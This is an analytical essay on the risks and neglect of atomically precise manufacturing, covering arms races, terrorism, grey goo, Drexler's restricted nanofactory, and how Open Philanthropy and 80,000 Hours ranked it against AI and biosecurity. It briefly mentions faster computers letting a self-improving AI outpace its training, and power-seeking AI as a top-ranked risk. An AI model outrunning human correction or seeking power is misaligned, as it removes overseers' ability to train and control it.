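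Existing nuclear weapons could keep a lead from being decisive, a problem Phoenix's interview does not address. A country with a large new arsenal would still face ruin if its rival could launch even a few surviving nuclear missiles. To prevent this, the new weapons would have to find and destroy the missiles before launch or stop them in flight. Huge numbers of cheap sensors and drones might be good at both, so existing nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt the scenario but not to dismiss it.

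Umbrello and Baum (2018) are more optimistic in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*. They point out that only ten of roughly 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended arms race. They also think that most states want precise weapons with less destructive power. By making such weapons cheaper, APM might help the United States and Russia give up nuclear arms. This would reduce the risk of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

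The historical comparison is weak. Nuclear weapons are rare partly because they are expensive and difficult to make, and the argument about APM is that it would remove those obstacles. The point about precision is better, but precision also carries risks. Umbrello and Baum acknowledge that states are more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones. Precise weapons that threatened a rival's missiles could also lead the rival to keep more missiles or launch them sooner.

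### Small groups

APM might also let an individual or a terrorist organisation mass-produce weapons cheaply. Umbrello and Baum consider this a more serious concern than an arms race between states. The energy limit offers little protection against this, because a factory drawing one megawatt, about as much as a large office building, could make 1.7 tonnes of products a day on the assumptions above.

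A group would still need a factory able to make weapons and a design for them. Neither would necessarily stay secret. Drexler and Pamlin point out that the essential tools for APM would include software and design information, which, unlike enriched uranium, people can copy and pass on.

Phoenix gave some grounds for hope. He noted that people have not pursued many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology, and that petrol might have sounded terrifying in advance but never became a major threat as an incendiary. These examples show that capability doesn't always lead to harm, but they are not very reassuring about a technology that might let one group do global damage, because a single exception would be enough to cause that damage.

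Umbrello and Baum think the rest of the world could use APM to defend itself, through better sensors and faster vaccine development. They tentatively expect the military effects to be good overall, partly because few groups want to cause global destruction. But the surveillance that would find those groups could also help a government oppress its people. The worst case would be an oppressive world government with no rivals to remove it.

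Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Phoenix had reversed his earlier view and come to think that gradual, public development by a community of hobbyists and academics would be safer than a secret government programme. He reasoned that public development would have no military component and would make a destabilising lead less likely. But it would also spread the knowledge much more widely. Phoenix recognised this, and suggested that a funder ask a group of experts whether APM was too dangerous to develop in this way.

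### Grey goo

The best-known nanotechnology disaster scenario is grey goo, in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have consumed the Earth's resources. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed worried about this scenario least. Drexler said it could not happen by accident, because a nanofactory is a fixed machine that needs prepared feedstock and has nothing in common with a free-living organism.

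Someone who wanted to make grey goo would have to shrink the factory and make it mobile. Phoenix said each machine would also need, among other things, its own feedstock processor, an efficient computer and a way of gathering materials, while remaining too small to clean up easily. He thought grey goo would serve no practical purpose, and that other dangers from APM would arrive well before it. Jones and Marblestone also considered a grey goo catastrophe distant and perhaps unlikely.

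It makes sense to worry about weapons first, because a state could make dangerous weapons with an ordinary nanofactory, while grey goo would require several further inventions. Grey goo's lack of a practical purpose is less reassuring than its difficulty, because someone might want to cause destruction for its own sake. Phoenix thought it likely that somebody would eventually try. Drexler and Phoenix held that runaway replicators were physically possible in principle, but Open Philanthropy was highly uncertain whether they were, how much APM would help someone build them, and whether anyone would do so.

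Rapid copying alone is not enough to take over the planet. The fastest algae, for example, double every couple of hours in good conditions, but they soon run short of light or nutrients. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that artificial replicators could outcompete living things because they would be made of better parts. That is possible, but nobody has shown that such a machine could gather its own materials and energy while competing with organisms that have evolved to do so.

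### Faster computers, and effects in the other direction

80,000 Hours repeated the military concerns in 2022 and called the risks substantial and "perhaps even existential", meaning that they might threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential. Its profile lists four risks. Widespread access to APM might let people make things as destructive as nuclear weapons or catastrophic pandemics. States might develop new kinds of weapons even if the public had no access. APM could also let weapons designers work much faster, and it might produce more powerful computers, which could increase the risks from transformative AI.

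Drexler told Open Philanthropy that, by a conservative estimate, APM might cut the power needed for a given computation by a factor of about a million. He imagined arrays of billions of processors, each of which would run at a gigahertz, occupy a few cubic micrometres and use less than a microwatt. A billion of them would fit into a few cubic millimetres and use less than a kilowatt, though cooling them would be the main difficulty.

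Umbrello and Baum explain that faster computers could be dangerous because they might let a self-improving AI system pass from below human ability to far above it in less time. People would then have less opportunity to train it to behave well. For this reason, some AI researchers have argued that advanced AI should come before APM.

The danger depends on whether APM or transformative AI arrives first. If APM came first, it could make transformative AI arrive sooner. But if APM arrives by 2040, transformative AI will probably already exist, though APM could still make it more powerful. AI has also advanced so far on ordinary chips since 2022 that there may be little time left for APM to come first.

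80,000 Hours also gives reasons why APM might reduce existential risk. Better medicine could make the world more resilient to pandemics. States might replace nuclear weapons with weapons that are more useful to them and less dangerous to humanity as a whole. It concludes that it does not know whether developing APM would be good or bad.

Umbrello and Baum lean towards thinking APM would be good overall, although they too say that no definitive conclusion is possible. They consider material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI and space travel, without quantifying any of them. Their conclusion relies heavily on environmental benefits, because cheap solar cells and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. Solar power has become much cheaper since 2018 without APM, so that benefit now looks smaller. They also add the good and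 bad effects together, which lets a cleaner environment make up for a higher chance of extinction. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk, as 80,000 Hours does, would be less willing to accept that trade-off.

### Drexler's answer

Drexler said that APM would enable "new and powerful weapons" in *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead, 2014). But he told Open Philanthropy three months later that he saw no risk of large-scale accidents, because the technology consists essentially of small-scale chemistry and mechanical devices, and anyone who made a dangerous product would have to do so on purpose.

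Drexler's main safeguard is a restricted nanofactory, which could make only a narrow range of safe products. Its makers might carefully widen the range over time. Converting it to make weapons would be very difficult without tools as capable as an unrestricted factory, and anyone with such tools would have little need to convert it. Drexler thought that ensuring people built only safe factories was mainly an institutional problem.

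He recommended that states run cooperative and transparent national programmes. He and Pamlin want scientists from different countries to work together in the same laboratories, so that each government can see what the others are doing. If inspectors cannot recognise a dangerous laboratory from outside, having foreign scientists inside it may be the best monitoring available.

He also worried that a debate centred on arms control would frame the technology wrongly. APM could reduce competition for oil, metals and other scarce resources, removing some causes of future wars. A government that prepared to use APM in those wars would be taking needless risks over conflicts that the technology might prevent. He preferred to start with energy, clean water, medicine and other uses that could benefit every country.

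He has long been concerned about framing. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a book he co-wrote, describes how commercial rivalry and secrecy could turn into military rivalry, with advanced nanotechnology arriving during an arms race among many countries. If governments expect a contest, they have a reason to work in secret, and their secrecy makes the contest more likely. But resources are only one cause of war, and a government that feared a rival's decisive lead would still fear it if energy were plentiful.

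He thought governments could probably control access to nanofactories with policies like those for nuclear weapons. But he admitted that current policy offered no effective way to stop someone from developing nanofactories independently, which is the greatest difficulty for his position. Restricted factories would therefore protect against people who got them from a responsible supplier, but not against a state that built its own, which is the case that worried Phoenix most.

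That leaves cooperation as the way to deal with a state that develops its own APM, but a government could join a shared programme while secretly running another. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Drexler and Pamlin's comparison suggests that cheating on APM would be harder to detect than cheating on nuclear weapons.

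Drexler thought that discussing policy fairly early would be useful, but that a major research effort would be premature until more people accepted that APM was feasible. This timing is a problem because once governments were convinced, they would also have a reason to race to develop APM.

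## How neglected was it, and how did it rank against AI and biosecurity?

In 2015 almost nobody was studying the dangers of APM, and few people were trying to build it. Open Philanthropy found three small non-profits concerned with APM or molecular nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. Open Philanthropy had no figures for the third, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The US government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology in 2015, but Open Philanthropy knew of no focused effort anywhere to develop APM. Academics who worked on the ethics of nanotechnology mostly studied nanomaterials. Many scholars of responsible innovation knew about the dispute between Drexler and Smalley but took it as a warning against studying technologies so far in the future.

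Few people were working on either the risks of APM or the technology itself. One more person working on the risks could therefore make a large difference, but the risks were also less urgent because so few people were working on the technology. 80,000 Hours makes both points at the start of its profile. Open Philanthropy added that APM did not yet pose a significant risk, and that nobody could know how much attention it would get as it matured.

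In 2022, Snodin also estimated that $10–100 million a year was going into well-directed technical research, but very little by comparison into what he calls nanotechnology strategy, or working out how to make the technology's arrival go well. He thought that the equivalent of zero to half a full-time person had worked on strategy within effective altruism at any time in the previous five years, with another 0.2 to 0.6 at the Foresight Institute. He expected to spend about a quarter of his own time on it over the next year, with an even chance of doing very little.

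80,000 Hours gives different figures in its profile, which attributes to Snodin an estimate of about one full-time person, roughly the sum of the top ends of his two ranges. The profile also recommends that at least two or three people work on the problem full time. Snodin recommends two or three people spending at least half their time on it within three years, and perhaps the equivalent of four full-time people within five. The profile's target is about twice his three-year target, and 80,000 Hours does not explain the difference. On either set of figures, one new researcher would roughly double the field.

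In September 2020 the Future of Humanity Institute was trying to expand this work by advertising for researchers to study routes to APM and their strategic implications, according to a comment on a forum post by Michael Aird. Oxford began freezing the institute's hiring the same year. In 2024 Shvydun and colleagues still found no unified discipline of APM, and complained that older, speculative papers dominated much of the literature.

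### Why the field stayed small

The neglect of APM is a warning to newcomers if scientists had good grounds for thinking APM would not work, but it may be an opportunity if they ignored the field because of an old quarrel.

Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for an explanation in the organisation's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He compared molecular nanotechnology with cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In both cases, early advocates wrote for the general public before doing much technical work. The press coverage annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected that it was also bringing in large amounts of money. The advocates were dismissive of these scientists, whom they most needed to recruit, and the scientists then worked to keep the advocates out. When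 the US government organised its nanotechnology programme, it largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser described these as rough impressions and acknowledged that doubts about feasibility might entirely explain the slow growth. His detailed examples of exclusion, such as blocked memberships and a threatened boycott of a supplier, are weak evidence about nanotechnology because they all come from cryonics, and from a history written by a cryonicist.

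The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about why progress was slow. Drexler thought the lack of consensus about feasibility and methods was holding up development. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting funded. Both could be partly right, but Jones's explanation also accounts for the slow progress of the people who did try.

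### What could a funder do?

Open Philanthropy listed four things a donor might try:

- Hold meetings and commission research to build a consensus on whether APM is feasible.
- Pay for policy research, for example on arms control, surveillance or the effects of APM on AI.
- Support the development of APM and try to steer it.
- Monitor progress and step in later.

Funding could probably make the field grow. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would expand it significantly. Muehlhauser found that the usual methods of building a field, such as workshops, fellowships and research centres, often succeed. He thought $10–20 million from philanthropists and other early funders of bioethics had probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics.

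Open Philanthropy was unsure whether faster progress towards APM would be good or bad, and wanted to weigh the risks and benefits before funding it. Even a feasibility study, which seems the most harmless option, could speed up progress. If Drexler was right that disagreement about feasibility was holding up development, a study that settled the question in his favour would remove the main obstacle to building the technology. Policy research might have little influence until more people believed that APM was possible. Only monitoring avoided both problems, and it needs very little money.

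### Open Philanthropy's two rankings

Open Philanthropy published two spreadsheets in 2015 that compared APM with other global catastrophic risks, one with an update in March and the other with an update in September.

| Cause | March: priority | March: risk | September: status | September: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Searching for a full-time specialist | High |
| AI | 2 | High | Trial hire for a full-time role | High |
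| APM | 4 | Medium | Priority 4, no work planned | Medium-low |

The September version graded each cause separately for two kinds of disaster. Beckstead's *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2015) defined a Level 1 event as a chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event as one that ends in human extinction. He argued that a funder concerned with the distant future should try to prevent both, because Level 1 events are much more likely than Level 2 events for almost every risk, and civilisation might never fully recover from one.

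APM received "Medium-low" on both levels. For Level 1, the staff thought a disaster would probably require a global war, and that APM's contribution to such a war would be questionable. For Level 2, they considered the worst scenario highly unlikely. They had also heard no strong ideas for reducing the risks of APM specifically, though they were unsure how much the proposals might improve if the area received more attention.

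The staff did not explain why they lowered the overall grade from "Medium". The new grading method is a more likely reason than new research on APM, because they had already completed their investigation by March.

Both grades are open to objection. The Level 1 reasoning assumes APM would be an extra weapon in a war that would happen anyway, but Phoenix's main fear was that APM would help start the war. The worst scenario in the Level 2 grade was grey goo, the danger the interviewees worried about least. The staff never separately assessed whether a war fought with APM weapons could cause extinction.

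However, a higher risk grade might not have changed APM's position. Geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids, had the same overall grade as APM in September, "Medium-low", and the staff considered them less likely to cause extinction. Yet storms were priority 2 and APM was priority 4, because storms offered a donor "relatively strong opportunities". Climate change had a higher risk grade than APM but was also priority 4, because other funders were already paying for most of the useful work. A lack of good funding opportunities also held APM back, even though almost no one was working on it.

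### Why biosecurity and AI came first

Governments spent large sums on biosecurity, so it was hardly neglected, but Open Philanthropy still put it first in March because it saw many gaps in that spending and few philanthropists filling them. It considered biological risks the most threatening on its list, except possibly AI. Some preparations would also help against both natural and engineered outbreaks, so a donor could see results long before the worst danger arrived.

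AI is the closer comparison, because in 2014 it was also a speculative risk that few funders took seriously. Open Philanthropy first asked why mainstream computer scientists had paid so little attention to the arguments about it. A conference in January 2015 and the open letter that followed persuaded the staff that a wide range of experts now thought the risks were real and that useful research could begin. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to that research. In March, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether this left room for more funding. GiveWell reports that by September Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of about $1.2 million to the same programme and given AI a higher priority.

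Experts did not agree that APM was possible. Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making it safe, while two AI organisations had already published such agendas for AI. The September update says that Open Philanthropy did not plan to prioritise APM in the near future. A later list of its catastrophic risk programmes covers biosecurity, advanced AI, forecasting and general capacity-building, but not APM.

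### 80,000 Hours' changing labels

80,000 Hours was more favourable at first. In August 2022 its profile carried the label "Potentially top depending on fit". EA Forum's *Atomically precise manufacturing*, a reference page last edited that month, gives another 80,000 Hours label, "potential highest priority area", for problems that might turn out to be among the most important after closer study. By late 2025 the profile was labelled "Sometimes recommended".

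The text below the label hardly changed, so there is no sign that new evidence about APM caused the demotion. In both versions, 80,000 Hours says it has more concrete ways to reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics, and that nuclear weapons and transformative AI are more likely than APM to threaten humanity's existence. The first reason is about tractability and the second is about importance, and both are compatible with APM being neglected.

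In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) describes the new ranking that followed in June. The ranking placed the danger of a small group using AI to seize power high on the list, and treated nuclear weapons as part of great power conflict.

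Small Wars Journal's *What Are the Most Pressing World Problems?* (2026) reproduces the ranking as of January 2026. Power-seeking AI systems came first, ahead of the concentration of power in a few hands and engineered pandemics. A group of emerging challenges was fourth and conflict between great powers fifth. The last four were, in order, factory farming, wild animal suffering, health in poor countries and climate change.

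APM is not one of the nine. Nor is it among the six "emerging priorities" in 80,000 Hours' site menu from June 2026, which include space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Another of the six, catastrophic AI misuse, covers people using AI to create new and extremely dangerous weapons. These could include weapons made with APM, among many other kinds.

This absence is weak evidence about APM itself. 80,000 Hours says it no longer actively investigates issues unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. Its ranking of APM would therefore probably stay the same even if the technology's prospects improved.

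Snodin himself ranked the fields much closer together. He imagined an aspiring researcher equally suited to nanotechnology strategy, biorisk, AI safety and AI governance, and put nanotechnology only "a bit below" the others, because it needed very few people and could probably find them among those it suited better than the alternatives. This is compatible with a low place on a list for thousands of readers, since a chemist with good judgement might be right to choose nanotechnology even though most readers would be wrong to.

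### The ranking in 2008

APM had once ranked much higher. Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), reported the results of an informal survey at a conference in Oxford that July. They had asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median answers were:

| Cause of death | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
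|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

So the typical participant considered nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction, and more likely to cause a smaller catastrophe. These were quick guesses by people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophic risk, and they are better evidence of opinion at the time than of the size of either danger.

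Concern has since shifted from APM towards AI. In a comment on the forum post *Five areas I wish EAs gave more focus*, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff put the risk from AI at around 10% and the risk from nanotechnology "much lower", without giving a number. Aird wrote in 2020 that APM had been among the most prominent existential risks until about 2010, and that there had been little public discussion of why attention then fell. The two organisations' assessments partly fill that gap, but neither contains a discovery that made APM look safer. AI advanced quickly while APM did not, which is a good reason to rank AI above APM but a weaker reason to dismiss APM, because people had always expected its dangers to be distant.

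### Why neglect was not enough

In theory, neglect is a very strong argument for working on nanotechnology strategy. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human authority. If only one person works on nanotechnology strategy, a newcomer would increase that workforce by 100%, compared with about 0.1% for AI alignment and control.

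Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10% for AI and 0.1% for APM. The second figure is only an illustration, but it is roughly what Snodin's 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2040 without transformative AI would imply if one such arrival in ten ended in catastrophe. The advantage of working on APM would then be:

1,000 (from neglect) × 1/100 (from importance) = 10

On these numbers, an extra person would do ten times as much good working on APM as on AI if the two problems were equally tractable. They would do more good on AI only if a 1% increase in effort solved more than ten times as large a share of the AI problem as of the APM problem.

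Both organisations had reason to think the gap was at least that large. Open Philanthropy had heard no strong proposals, and 80,000 Hours was "pretty unsure" how to reduce the risks. The calculation is also least reliable when almost no one works in the field. A second researcher doubles the effort, but may not find a way to reduce the danger if the first has not. Most of the benefit might come from learning whether anything useful can be done, which the formula does not measure well.

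### Starting early or waiting

The best reason to wait is that a long and visible period of development would probably come before any danger. A funder could therefore spend the money on AI or pandemics now and return to APM when there was something specific to regulate. Marblestone similarly advised Open Philanthropy to monitor the field and periodically reassess the science, the risks and the best way to organise research.

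Snodin agreed that most of the effort could wait, but gave two reasons to do some of it now. First, it takes time to develop the basic concepts and for new people to learn the subject, and some of this work has to happen in order, so adding many people later would not make up for a late start. Second, the first people to take a subject seriously may have unusual influence when governments begin to ask for advice.

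He suggested three projects. Researchers could work out what they would do if they knew advanced nanotechnology would arrive in 2032, and keep that plan in reserve. They could also forecast the technology's most important effects, or identify the laboratories and bottlenecks where unexpected progress would first show. All three projects would be cheap, and none would involve helping to build APM.

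Early work could also do harm. Snodin thought speeding up the technology would probably be a mistake, because its effects might be very good or very bad and faster progress could be hard to reverse. Visible progress attracts interest and funding, which lead to more progress. Because APM gets so little attention at present, even a little publicity could make a noticeable difference. He considered talk of military uses particularly undesirable, because it could push development toward them. A careful study of how soon APM might arrive could also help someone trying to build it, and poor early work might put policymakers off the subject for years.

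Muehlhauser's history suggests that publicity does not always speed up a technology. Drexler's ideas received a great deal of press coverage from the 1980s onwards, which may have turned scientists against them. But a government that came to see APM as a decisive weapon could fund its own programme without first winning over university chemists, so Snodin's warning about military talk is still sound.

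Snodin wanted researchers to seek advice from people they trusted before publishing, and suggested that funders ask them to commit to doing so. This precaution is sensible, but outsiders cannot correct mistakes in work they never see, and Snodin found that talking to people who want to accelerate the technology was often very helpful for strategy research.

The case for funding a few researchers is stronger than the case for funding a large programme or none. For the cost of a few salaries, they could watch the field and prepare plans, and they can partly control the main risk, which is drawing attention to APM. The case for more people depends on finding work that would directly reduce the danger, and neither organisation found any.
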